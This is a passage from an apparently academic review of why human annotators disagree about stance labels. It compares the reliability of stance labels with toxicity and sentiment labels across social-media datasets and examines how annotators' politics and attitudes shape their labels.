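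The tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled for both stance and sentiment suggest that annotators do not simply copy one label to the other, even though the two have similar scores. According to the survey *Stance Detection on Social Media*, about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target were positive in sentiment, and so were about 33% of the tweets against it. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.12. Copying would have produced a much stronger association.

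Sentiment is a poor stand-in for toxicity, though. The annotators of the Punjabi songs agreed far more on toxicity than on sentiment, so stance labels could be at least as reliable as sentiment labels and still be less reliable than toxicity labels. The results from *Mawqif-XT* and Khare and colleagues are strong evidence against the idea that relational labels are always less reliable than intrinsic ones, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that stance labels are less reliable than toxicity labels.

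### Stance towards a rumour

The PHEME threads offer another test of whether relational judgments are harder. For a source tweet, annotators decided whether the author presented its claim as true. They could usually do that from the tweet alone, so the judgment is close to an intrinsic one. For a reply, they had to relate one person's message to another's. Zubiaga and colleagues found that individual judgments matched the majority 81.1% of the time for source tweets but only 62.2% for replies. They attribute the difference to source tweets being less ambiguous and needing less context.

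Annotators also had four options for replies but only three for source tweets. The extra option gave them one more way to differ, so part of the drop in agreement would probably have happened even if the replies had been as clear as the source tweets.

The other PHEME labels suggest that replies are harder to label in general. The options for certainty and evidence were the same for source tweets and replies, yet agreement with the majority fell from 68.8% for source tweets to 59.8% for replies on certainty, and from 74.9% to 58.3% on evidence. The drop of about 17 percentage points for evidence was nearly as large as the 19-point drop for stance. Replies on Twitter are often short and leave words out, which makes almost anything about them harder to judge.

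Among the replies, annotators matched the majority slightly more often on stance than on certainty, even though certainty had only three options. The figures may cover slightly different sets of tweets, because annotators did not have to label certainty or evidence for a reply they had marked as a comment. The percentages are also not corrected for chance. Still, nothing in PHEME suggests that stance was the least reliable of the three labels.

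Agreement with the majority is usually higher than agreement between pairs, because each annotator's answer helps form the majority. If four of five annotators choose *comment*, 80% of them match the majority but only 60% of the pairs match. Baheti and colleagues overlook this when they compare their 85.1% pairwise agreement on stance with 62.3% from PHEME. The PHEME figure measures how often individual answers match the majority, and it also pools stance with certainty and evidence. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which project had the more reliable stance labels.

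### Why some stance datasets score much higher than others

Stance datasets published in 2026 range from moderate to near-perfect agreement. Huang and colleagues report the highest scores. Agreement falls in between for *TikStance* (Zhang, Niu and Zhang, 2026), which covers TikTok discussions about American politicians, and *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026), which covers news about the war in Ukraine.

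| Dataset | Texts labelled | Annotators per text | Agreement on stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 40 statements from group discussions | four graduate students | Fleiss' kappa 0.397, alpha 0.558 |
| Khare and colleagues | 250 Reddit comments | two | kappa 0.535 and 0.579 |
| *Mawqif-XT* | Arabic tweets | three | Fleiss' kappa 0.564 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 161 TikTok videos and 13,876 comments | three, from a trained team of twelve | alpha 0.722 to 0.743 |
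| Mohanty and colleagues | 150 news sentences | two | kappa 0.77 |
| Huang and colleagues | 39,600 Reddit posts and comments | three crowdworkers | alpha 0.74 to 0.96 by topic |

All six have one label for each side and one for texts that take neither, so the number of options cannot explain the spread. Part of it is probably due to how openly the writers state their views. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the four students labelled remarks from spoken discussions, and all of them agreed on only 37.5% of the remarks. Huang and colleagues traced many of their disputed cases to irony, indirect references and weak wording such as "maybe".

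Two older datasets show how high agreement can be when the author's side is plain. *MULTIOPED* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) pairs questions such as "Is Trump Right To Criticize Mail-In Voting?" with one-sentence summaries of two opposing editorials, such as "It's far too risky for an election". The summaries average six words, and a human writer had already condensed each editorial's argument into one of them. Three crowdworkers per item judged whether each of 500 summaries supported or opposed the proposition in the question, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.81. Kappa was 0.65 when workers sorted the questions into nine news topics, an intrinsic label, although a lower score is unsurprising with more options.

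In *Stance Detection on Tweets* (2018), two annotators agreed on 686 of 700 tweets about sports clubs, for a kappa of 0.96. The paper suggests that the subject made the task unusually easy. People who tweet about a sports club probably make it clear which side they are on.

Annotators in both of these older projects could only label a text as for or against, so they could not disagree about whether it took a side. In ordinary conversations, annotators have to decide that first, so the scores from these projects are a poor guide to how well annotators would do on such conversations.

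Training may help, but the published scores do not isolate its effect. Zhang and colleagues gave their twelve annotators a shared training session on sarcasm, quotations, emojis and partisan slogans. Three people then labelled each item independently. Items they disagreed on went through another round of labelling before the researchers calculated alpha, so the scores of 0.722 to 0.743 are almost certainly higher than they would have been after the first round. The team had also removed comments that were off topic or impossible to interpret. Huang and colleagues recruited through a crowdsourcing platform and still reported higher scores, so high agreement evidently does not require a trained team.

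Topic also affects reliability, but perhaps less than the alphas reported by Huang and colleagues suggest. Their alpha is highest for human clinical trials (0.96) and lower for abortion (0.79), euthanasia (0.76) and mandatory vaccination (0.74). They suggest that people state their views more clearly on scientific and procedural subjects than on fundamental moral conflicts. Their raw agreement rates fit this explanation less well, because annotators agreed slightly more often on items about abortion (92.6%) than on items about gene editing (91.2%).

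The published alphas are also hard to reconcile with the other published figures. If the agreement rates are shares of matching pairs, alpha can be estimated from those rates and the label shares. The estimate for clinical trials is about 0.91, compared with the published 0.96, and the estimate for abortion is about 0.88, compared with the published 0.79. Across all six topics, the estimates run from about 0.79 to 0.91. Agreement is high by either calculation, but the topics differ less in the estimates, and abortion moves up to roughly the level of organ transplants.

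Mohanty and colleagues' results show how the choice of coefficient complicates comparisons even within one project. Two annotators agreed on 86% of sentences for stance, and two agreed on an average of 85.7% of articles for nine yes-or-no labels describing how the news was framed. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for stance but a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.71 for framing. The adjusted version sets chance agreement at the level expected if every option were equally common. Applied to the stance labels, it would give 0.79. This is still higher than the framing figure, mainly because stance had three options instead of two, which lowers the assumed chance agreement.

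### Where the claim holds

The evidence that stance labels are less reliable than toxicity labels is strongest for replies in a conversation, when few replies take a side and the task is to find them. Deciding whether a chatbot sided with its user is closer to that task than to labelling tweets about a named topic. High reliability scores on topic datasets are therefore weak evidence that labels of chatbot behaviour are reliable.

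There is little evidence that labels for stance towards a named country or topic are less reliable than toxicity labels. In studies of this kind of stance, the stance labels were about as reliable as sentiment labels, or more so, and the one available reliability score for toxicity was lower than the scores for stance. When writers state their position openly, annotators can agree on stance more than annotators in most projects agree on toxicity.

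A direct test would have the same people label the same replies for stance and toxicity, using a sample in which toxic replies are as common as replies that take a side. Both labels would need the same number of options, so the first stance question could be only whether a reply takes a side. The sample would also have to be large. Khare and colleagues used 250 comments, and their confidence intervals for stance and sentiment are each more than 0.2 wide, which is as large as the gap between stance and offensiveness in ToxiChat.

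## Why do careful annotators disagree about stance?

Careful annotators can disagree about stance because a text may leave unclear what its author is judging, whether the author takes a side, or how to label a mixed view. The crowdworkers hired by Mohammad and colleagues rated the instructions 4.4 out of 5 for clarity, yet agreement was below 60% on 28% of the tweets. The researchers suggest that some of these tweets were too ungrammatical or vague to label, and that some annotators misunderstood what they read.

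### Unclear targets

Annotators may disagree about what a writer is judging even when they agree on which side the writer takes. When Mohammad and colleagues asked annotators about both, an average of 73.1% gave the majority answer on stance, but only 66.2% did on whether the tweet expressed an opinion about the target, about something else, or about nothing. The second question had fewer options, which should have made agreement easier.

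In a conversation, the target of a stance could be a claim, the person who made it, or the way they put it. Someone who replies "You're right, but there's no need to be rude" accepts the claim and objects to the tone. Li and colleagues give a harder case from SCRum-9, their multilingual rumour dataset. A Portuguese tweet quotes Pfizer's chief executive as saying that two vaccine doses offer very limited protection, then calls the vaccine "garbage juice". The reply is about the enormous amount of money going to the laboratories. An annotator would probably choose *confirming* if they took the target to be the poster's contempt for the vaccine, but would choose *commenting* if they took it to be the quoted claim, because the reply doesn't mention protection. Under the instructions, annotators label the reply's stance towards the source tweet, which fits either reading.

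A writer's view of a person can also differ from their view of that person's actions. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark for the political stances of AI models, compares three ways of measuring stance. When the results conflict, annotators check whether the model's answer was mainly about the target or about an action.

### Stance the reader has to infer

Another pair in SCRum-9 begins with a report that police arrested six people for smuggling weapons in a madrasa. The reply is "Save the country, close the madrasas". The person replying never says that the report is true, but the demand makes most sense if they believe the report. An annotator who accepts that inference would choose *confirming*, while one who wants an explicit statement would choose *commenting*.

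Inferences like this are common in the Twitter dataset by Villa-Cox and colleagues, which has separate labels for explicit and implicit stance. Of its 1,624 support labels, 76% are implicit, compared with 23% of its 2,078 denial labels. The collection method probably widened this gap, because the researchers looked for responses containing words such as "lie", "fake" and "not true", or links to fact-checking sites. People who use those words about the original tweet are denying it explicitly, while people who agree with the tweet are more likely to use them about somebody else. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary replies.

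Villa-Cox and colleagues say the implicit cases are much harder to classify, but they don't report separate agreement scores for explicit and implicit labels. Their overall kappa of 0.89 is also too high. A second annotator checked 55% of the labels the first annotator was confident about and matched 86.8% of those checked. The researchers counted a mismatch as a disagreement only if the second annotator was confident too, which raised agreement to 92%. Using the 86.8% match rate and the published label shares, kappa would be a little over 0.8. Even that figure excludes the cases the first annotator was unsure about.

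*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) links inference to disagreement more directly. Two of its authors, both German speakers who knew German politics, labelled 1,000 tweets as *antagonism*, *criticism* or *none*. They agreed on 74.6% of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.57. When one chose *criticism* and the other *none*, the criticism was often implicit and depended on context. Criticising someone is close to taking a stance against them, although these labels don't measure stance itself.

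### Sarcasm and quotation

An annotator who misses the sarcasm in "Great plan, what could possibly go wrong?" will record support for a plan that the writer is mocking. But annotators can also disagree about a joke that they all understood. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, discuss a tweet suggesting that Donald Trump must love April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three of six annotators called it offensive, a split that Zhang and Çöltekin attribute to different views of whether mocking a politician is offensive.

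Quotation makes stance hard to label because a writer may repeat a claim to reject it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) pair harmful or false statements with replies that challenge them. In one pair, the first writer calls a Covid vaccine "experimental gene therapy", and the second repeats the phrase to say that it is inaccurate. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest shared run of text averaged 3.4 words. People often leave out quotation marks online, so an annotator who skims for familiar phrases could easily label the second writer as endorsing the claim.

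Some annotators object to quoted words even when the writer condemns their use. In an example from Zhang and Çöltekin, two of five annotators labelled a comment offensive although it criticised men who call their girlfriends degrading names. They may have missed the writer's point, or thought that repeating the names was offensive anyway. Only missing the point would be a reason to mislabel the writer's stance.

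### What "neutral" covers

A catch-all *neutral* or *none* option can both cause disagreement and hide it. An annotator might have to use it for a balanced judgment such as "Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses" as well as for tweets that ignore Clinton. *Mawqif-XT* defines *none* as either no evidence of a side or irrelevance to the target. If one annotator thinks a tweet is off topic and another finds it relevant but unclear, both could choose *none*, and their labels would count as agreement.

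Two thirds of the stance disagreements in *Mawqif-XT* involved the label *none*. The other third were presumably between *favor* and *against*.

The boundary between *neutral* and the other options is also hard to draw for another relational label, entailment between images and sentences. Annotators decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new labels for each image-sentence pair, which originally had only one. The new majority label was *neutral* for 23% of the pairs originally labelled *entailment* and 15% of those labelled *contradiction*. Labels rarely switched directly between *entailment* and *contradiction*.

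Annotators often recognise that another label could fit. In SCRum-9, they gave a second choice or said they were highly uncertain in 26% of their annotations. Average agreement was 0.49 on first choices and 0.60 when the researchers also counted second choices and confidence. Some of that rise is automatic, because answers spread over several labels overlap more easily than single choices do. The rise still suggests that some disagreements were over labels that were close to equally plausible.

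### Different thresholds

Annotators may see the same signs of a stance but require different amounts of evidence before they record one. One person might count "fair point" as agreement, while another might treat it as politeness. Annotators' own politics could also affect how much evidence they require.

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* gives the clearest figures, although its annotators labeled stigma, not stance. The newcomer among them marked stigma in 67% of 150 texts, while two experienced colleagues marked it in 30% and 25%. Even if the newcomer marked every text that the colleagues did, these rates would produce disagreement on at least 37% of texts with the first colleague and 42% with the second. The newcomer disagreed with them on 46% and 45% of texts, so the difference in marking rates accounts for at least four-fifths of the disagreement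 with each colleague.

The two experienced annotators marked stigma about equally often but frequently chose different texts. They agreed on 69% of the texts, which implies that both found stigma in only about 12% of all texts. Gwet's AC1 was 0.49 for this pair, compared with 0.08 and 0.11 for the pairs that included the newcomer. Cohen's kappa, which takes into account how often each annotator marks stigma, is about 0.2 for all three pairs. By that measure, the newcomer was no worse than the others at choosing the same texts as a colleague. The newcomer mainly had a lower threshold for marking stigma, which greatly reduced AC1.

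The annotators' rule for one of the hardest boundaries was to mark texts that displayed or described stigma but not texts that merely discussed it as a topic. In one post, a teenager complained that a parent called their ADHD diagnosis "an excuse". The teenager did not share that opinion, but the team decided that the post contained stigma because it described the family dismissing the diagnosis. Stance annotators face a similar problem when someone reports a view without endorsing it.

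### Partial agreement and the projection problem

A reply can accept part of a message and reject the rest, as in "Rents are too high, but a rent cap would make things worse". If the original message complained about rents and called for a cap, neither *agree* nor *disagree* describes the whole reply.

Zhang calls one version of this difficulty the projection problem. The main example is a tweet labeled for its stance on the target "Climate Change Is Real Concern". It begins, "Climate change is real, but carbon tax will destroy the economy". Zhang imagines one annotator choosing *favor*, because the tweet's author accepts the science, and two choosing *against*, because the author opposes the main policy response. A majority vote would record *against* and count the first annotator's label as an error.

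On Zhang's account, annotators first perceive the author's position on each dimension of the issue, and then compress those positions into one label, which Zhang calls projection. In a simple version, support for the science counts as +1, opposition to the tax counts as −1, and an annotator gives the science a weight of *w* and the policy the remaining 1 − *w*. The overall score is

*w* − (1 − *w*) = 2*w* − 1

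An annotator who gives the science more than half the weight gets a positive score and chooses *favor*, while one who gives the policy more than half chooses *against*. Both see the same two positions and disagree only about how much each should count.

More simply, the two labels could come from different readings of the target. Taken literally, the target is about whether climate change is a real concern, not about carbon taxes. An annotator who read it that way would probably choose *favor* without weighing anything.

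Zhang tested the idea on 300 texts from existing stance datasets, 60 for each of five targets. The same three graduate students labelled all the texts. They gave each text an overall stance label and a label on each of three dimensions, with an N/A option for any dimension the text didn't address. Apart from N/A, the options for both kinds of label were *favor* and *against* for three targets, and *favor*, *against* and *neutral* for the other two. For school closures, the dimensions were health and safety, equity and access, and criticism of the government and its policy.

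If projection causes disagreement, annotators should agree more on the dimensions than on the overall label. They did so in all 15 comparisons, by AC1 and by raw agreement:

| Target | Options | AC1, overall label | AC1, each dimension | AC1, dimension average | Dimensions ahead on a Fleiss-type kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 2 | 0.87 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 of 3 |
| Legalisation of abortion | 2 | 0.81 | 0.96, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 of 3 |
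| Anthony Fauci | 3 | 0.58 | 0.88, 0.84, 0.68 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 |
| Climate change | 2 | 0.56 | 0.86, 0.77, 0.90 | 0.84 | 1 of 3 |
| School closures | 3 | 0.21 | 0.75, 0.81, 0.56 | 0.71 | 3 of 3 |

Zhang also predicted that the gap would be larger for more complex targets. The gap was smallest for Biden, where political loyalty may settle most of the questions at once, and largest for school closures. But Zhang did not measure complexity independently, and the gap was second smallest for abortion, which raises several moral and legal questions.

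### How strong is the evidence for projection?

Using AC1 makes the result look more uniform than it is. AC1 tends to rise as labels become more lopsided, and the dimension labels were often more lopsided than the overall ones. A Fleiss-type kappa calculated from Zhang's published figures is higher for the dimension in only six of the 15 comparisons (last column of the table). A few of the differences are small enough to come from rounding. On the biodiversity dimension of climate change, the annotators matched 87.5% of the time, but random draws from the same pool of labels would have matched about 89% of the time. By either measure, agreement is much higher on the dimensions of school closures than on the overall label, except for criticism of government policy, where the difference is smaller.

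How Zhang treated N/A answers could explain part of that remaining lead. Zhang excluded them when calculating agreement. If one annotator thought that a text opposed closures on grounds of equity and another thought it didn't mention equity, their disagreement didn't count towards the equity score. On the overall label, a disagreement between *against* and *neutral* counted in full. Disagreements over whether a text takes a side at all are a large part of stance disagreement, so leaving many of them out of the dimension scores favours the dimensions. Zhang does not report how many pairs of answers remained after the exclusions.

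The dimensions may also have been easier to label because they were narrower. Annotators have a clearer idea of what to look for when a question is narrow, which would help them even if they never had to combine several judgments. Agreement tended to be highest on concrete subjects, such as Biden's health and competence, and lowest on broad ones, such as criticism of government policy. The research team used a language model to find recurring themes in the sampled texts, then chose the final three dimensions for each target. Zhang acknowledges that different dimensions might have produced different results. The explanation of the carbon-tax tweet used science, policy and urgency, but the students labelled climate texts for biodiversity, government policy, and public awareness and activism.

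Three annotators are too few to show how widely the pattern holds. Zhang reports a probability below 0.001 that all 15 comparisons would favour the dimensions by chance, but that figure is correct only if the comparisons are independent. The three comparisons for each target share the same overall label and the same texts. If only the five targets count as independent, the chance that all five would favour the dimensions is 1 in 32.

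A more direct test would use individual texts. If projection is the cause, annotators should disagree about the overall label mainly when they agree on the label for each dimension and those labels conflict. Each annotator should also tend to give more weight to the same dimension across texts. Zhang reports neither comparison. The study makes projection a plausible cause of disagreement on complicated issues, especially school closures, but doesn't show how much of that disagreement projection explains.

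Zhang also suspects that many of the tweets Mohammad and colleagues set aside had conflicting dimensions. Removing those tweets raised agreement with the majority from 73.1% to 81.85%, but it would have done so whatever caused the disagreements. Testing Zhang's explanation would require labeling the discarded tweets by dimension.

### Telling mistakes from valid disagreement

Annotators can disagree because one of them makes a mistake, such as overlooking the word "not", because they lack information, or because the same words have two defensible readings. Careful reading can't supply missing information. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may be hate speech depending on who wrote it. Experts in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) ran into this problem with a post about Pride month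 that contained an anti-gay slur. Some could read the slur as an insult and others as the writer's joke about themselves.

Gaps in the instructions can also look like differences of opinion. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) therefore separates cases where the instructions don't settle the answer from cases where the text doesn't contain enough information. Clearer instructions could resolve the first kind but not the second.

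Each explanation predicts something different when annotators return to a text:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Mistake | The annotator withdraws the label on a second look, or gives a reason that misreads the text |
| Missing information | Annotators converge after seeing the rest of the thread or learning who the writer is |
| Unclear instructions | Annotators converge after a rule settles the disputed kind of case |
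| Defensible readings | Annotators keep their labels with the same information, and accept each other's reasons |

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used a second round of judgments to separate mistakes from valid differences in labelling textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. They did not approve 11% of their own reasons, and 38% of the items had at least one label that its own annotators no longer supported. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when those labels were removed. The researchers deliberately chose items with a history of disagreement, so mistakes may be less common in ordinary data.

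Mistakes accounted for only part of the variation. After annotators checked their own work, items still averaged 1.5 different labels each, down from about 1.8. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only the labels that other annotators accepted, but removing labels that others reject is almost certain to raise agreement.

Reviewing labels doesn't always resolve disagreement. In one item, the first statement is that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own reasoning, which two other annotators accepted. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count the label as an error because its annotator withdrew it, though the annotator may have changed their mind after reading the other explanations.

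An annotator's habits can also help identify mistakes. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) argues that labels unusual for the person who gave them are the most likely to be inconsistent. If an annotator nearly always treats rhetorical questions as denials, a single *neutral* label for one of them is worth rechecking. But this check would miss mistakes by an annotator who consistently misunderstands the rules. The newcomer in the stigma study marked two-thirds of the texts, so a positive label was normal for that person whether or not it was justified.

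The pattern of votes on a text can narrow down the cause. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index for rating scales. Adapted to stance, it would be

2 × (the smaller of the *favor* and *against* shares) × (1 − *neutral* share)

If three of five annotators choose *favor* and two choose *neutral*, the index is 0, which would fit annotators using different thresholds. If the other two choose *against*, the index is 0.8, which would fit missed sarcasm, different targets or a mixed view. We can't tell from the index whether either reading is a mistake.

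Researchers can also ask the people who wrote the texts what they think. For *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021), annotators judged tweets by people whose survey answers on the same subjects were available. Comparing the labels with the answers can show when annotators agree with each other but are wrong about someone's opinion. Annotators can also misjudge emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that outside annotators often failed to identify the emotions that writers reported. But a mismatch with a survey doesn't prove that an annotator misread a tweet, since people can write things they don't believe or express themselves badly.

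## Does it matter who the annotators are?

Annotators' politics have little effect on stance labels when a writer states a position openly, and small, inconsistent effects when annotators have to infer the position. The effects on toxicity labels appear to be larger. For both kinds of label, an annotator's group poorly predicts how that person will label a particular text.

Researchers have studied three kinds of annotator characteristics. Demographics are facts such as age, gender and race. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) treats them as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Attitudes are a person's beliefs and values, including their politics. Topic knowledge is what they know about the people and issues in a text. Two women of the same age may disagree about immigration, and if two people both want less of it, one may know which parties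 agree with them while the other doesn't.

Most stance datasets have too few annotators to show whether it matters who they are. Three men aged 26, 27 and 32 guided the labelling of *PolitiSky24* (2025), which records Bluesky users' stances on US politics. The annotators of *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a dataset of conflicting political statements, reported their own politics, which were spread fairly evenly from left to right, but there were only 11 of them. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), which covers posts about Israel and Palestine, lists cultural and political bias among its dataset's limitations, even though the annotators were trained and their disagreements were settled.

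### Naming or hiding the party

Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025), in *Whose truth is it anyway?*, tested for political bias among about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and about 2,000 in the United States. Participants read sentences about what a party had said on four issues, then answered that the party was in favour, against, or taking no stance, or that they didn't know. Some read explicit sentences, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", while others read underspecified ones, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". The researchers also masked the party's name for some randomly chosen participants, replacing it with "X".

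The researchers measured ideological distance as the gap between a participant's and the party's positions on a left-right scale. Participants nearly always labelled the explicit sentences correctly, and distance had almost no effect on accuracy overall. The Dutch estimate implies a difference of at most about two percentage points between the closest and most distant participants. The researchers also tried three other measures of political closeness, such as whether participants had voted for the party, and found no bias with any.

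Distance from the party had small effects on accuracy for the underspecified sentences, and these varied by country and by which answers counted as correct. When only *no stance* was correct, Dutch participants far from the party were about 10 percentage points more accurate than those close to it. When an inferred position was also accepted for most of these sentences, distant participants in the US were about five points less accurate. Van der Velden and colleagues had predicted that distance would reduce accuracy. They describe the Dutch result as fitting that prediction, although it seems to go the other way, and their conclusion cites only the US as support. These results are weak evidence of a consistent political bias.

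About 85% of participants read a stance into the underspecified sentences when they saw the party's name, and about 80% did when they saw only "X". Knowledge of the party can't explain the 80%, so the wording probably does. Somebody who says that the tax system "must be changed" presumably dislikes the present one, and participants mostly labelled such sentences *against*. The exception was the sentence about immigrants crossing the border, which doesn't call for any change. Participants usually labelled it *no stance* when the party was hidden.

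Earlier research on Austrian elections, cited by van der Velden and colleagues, found that party names influence how people label a party's position. *ConStance* also warns that strong context can outweigh other signals when annotators label political tweets. When the party's name was hidden, annotators read stances into underspecified sentences only five points less often, though correct answers on a separate measure rose by about 15 points. Hiding the name did not change the effect of ideological distance in either country, but that effect was already small.

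The researchers preregistered the Dutch experiment, publishing their plan before they collected data, but did not preregister the US experiment. The plan was to use only the strict rule and to analyze each sentence separately. The researchers later added the lenient rule, pooled the sentences, and ran further analyses, including the one that produced the 85% and 80% figures. With so many comparisons, a few small effects could easily be due to chance.

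The results for political knowledge are also unclear. Participants who knew more about politics were more often correct in the Netherlands but less often correct in the US. The researchers conclude that knowledge clearly affects how people read underspecified sentences, but also say that their results did not support their prediction about it.

### Finding arguments under four guidelines

How much liberal and conservative annotators differ may depend on what they are asked to look for. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, had 1,013 Americans identify arguments in 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. Each annotator followed one of four guidelines and labelled about ten sentences. Under each guideline, a liberal woman, a liberal man, a conservative woman and a conservative man labelled every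 sentence, so each sentence received 16 labels.

The table gives the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the groups did not really differ. "No" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Guideline | What annotators look for | Consider the topic? | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an opinionated claim | not required | no | no | no |
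| 2 | a statement for or against something in the topic | required | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 | no |
| 3 | a claim backed by evidence or reasoning | required | ≤ 0.0001 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
| 4 | evidence for or against something in the topic | required | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.0001 |

Under guidelines 2 to 4, conservative men marked the most sentences as arguments. They also agreed least with the other groups, including conservative women.

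Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues argue that the complexity of the guidelines does not explain the differences between annotator groups. They measure complexity by how much a sentence must contain to count as an argument, which makes guideline 1 the simplest. They accept that complexity might explain why some groups marked more sentences than others. They base their argument on agreement between groups and on the performance of models trained on the labels, where conservative men stood out and the differences did not simply grow with complexity.

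Guideline 1 was also the only one that didn't ask annotators to consider how a sentence related to the topic. The significant differences therefore appeared only when annotators had to judge that relation, which is what we would expect if such judgments were more open to political influence. But this compares one guideline with three, and the guidelines also differed in their wording and examples. The researchers did not test whether the political gap under guideline 1 was significantly smaller than the gaps under the others.

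Most of the analysis concerns whether a sentence contains an argument, not which side the argument supports. The researchers merged supporting and opposing arguments before comparing how many sentences each group marked and how often groups agreed. They used the original labels in the significance tests, so where a guideline asked for the argument's direction, the tests mix disagreement about direction with disagreement about whether there was an argument. The results don't show that conservative men mistook one side for the other.

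The tests may also overstate how certain the differences are, because they treat about 2,400 labels per guideline as independent. Only about 250 people produced those labels, and an annotator who marks one doubtful sentence as an argument will probably mark others.

### Annotators' own opinions

An annotator's view of the topic is more specific than their position on a left-right scale. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021), 109 crowdworkers labelled search results about zoos or social networking sites on a seven-point scale from "strongly opposing" to "strongly supporting", and gave their own views on the same scale. Workers who favoured the topic tended to label the results as more favourable, with a correlation of 0.27. Agreement among the workers was poor, with an alpha of 0.21.

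That correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the ranks of workers' average labels. A worker's first label predicted the average of their other labels about as well, with a correlation of 0.31. Draws and colleagues suspect an anchoring effect, in which the first judgment influences the later ones. The same pattern could also arise if some workers see support more readily than others, both in the first result and in the rest.

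Workers disagreed most about results that took no clear side, such as "Are Zoos Good Or Bad For Animals/Wildlife?". For a second round, Draws and colleagues selected 480 clearly opinionated results on nine topics and required workers to have better records on the platform. Alpha rose to 0.79, and the correlation with workers' own views fell to a nonsignificant −0.07. This fits the idea that workers' opinions matter mainly when a text's stance is unclear. But the researchers changed both the texts and the workers, so either change could be responsible. With only 56 workers, the second round also had a roughly even chance of missing a correlation as large as the first round's.

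Draws and colleagues found no sign that topic knowledge mattered in the first round. Workers who said they knew a lot about the topic used about the same range of labels as the others. This is a weak test because the workers rated their own knowledge, and people often misjudge how much they know.

### Guessing a writer's politics

A writer's stance towards one target can hint at their wider politics. In *What Sounds “Right” to Me?*, Shen and Rosé (2021) showed 158 crowdworkers pairs of Reddit posts about the same politician, party or idea, and asked which writer was more likely to be left-leaning or right-leaning. The majority answers of left-leaning and right-leaning annotators differed on 28% of the pairs.

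That figure is less striking given how much the annotators disagreed overall. Alpha was 0.39 across all annotators. If they chose the two options about equally often, any two annotators picked at random would have disagreed on about 31% of the pairs. At most five people labelled each pair, so the right-leaning "majority" was often one person. People who never took part in Reddit and those who took part but avoided its political forums gave different majority answers on 26% of the pairs, nearly as often as left and right did.

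Shen and Rosé did find that annotators were less likely to attribute an abusive post to their own side. For example, right-leaning annotators were less likely than liberals to think that a post calling Joe Biden a "pedophile" came from the right. Shen and Rosé suggest that annotators may have wanted to make a good impression, but they might also have thought better of people who share their politics.

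Familiarity with the subject had at most a small effect. Alpha was 0.39 for people who regularly followed election news and 0.34 for those who didn't. But it was higher for Reddit users who avoided the site's political forums (0.43) than for those who knew them (0.39), the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with political talk on Reddit made labels more consistent.

The same kinds of difference appear outside stance labelling. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports statistically significant associations between labels and annotators' gender and political identity, for both images from the United States and Dutch texts. The differences could still be small, because even a small difference can be significant in a large set of labels.

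### The effects on toxicity labels

The associations are stronger in research on toxicity. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without using vulgar words. The table shows how annotators' characteristics correlated with their average ratings of those five.

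| Annotator's attitude | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 |

Annotators' specific attitudes predicted their ratings better than their general politics did, and much better than their gender or race. On average, Black annotators rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5), a gap that Sap and colleagues calculated as 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would rate the posts as more offensive than a randomly chosen white annotator about 58% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if the groups were the same.

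Conservative annotators tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic than other annotators did, even though the posts were not vulgar or prejudiced. Because their ratings were not lower for every kind of post, a single correction for each annotator's politics would make some labels worse.

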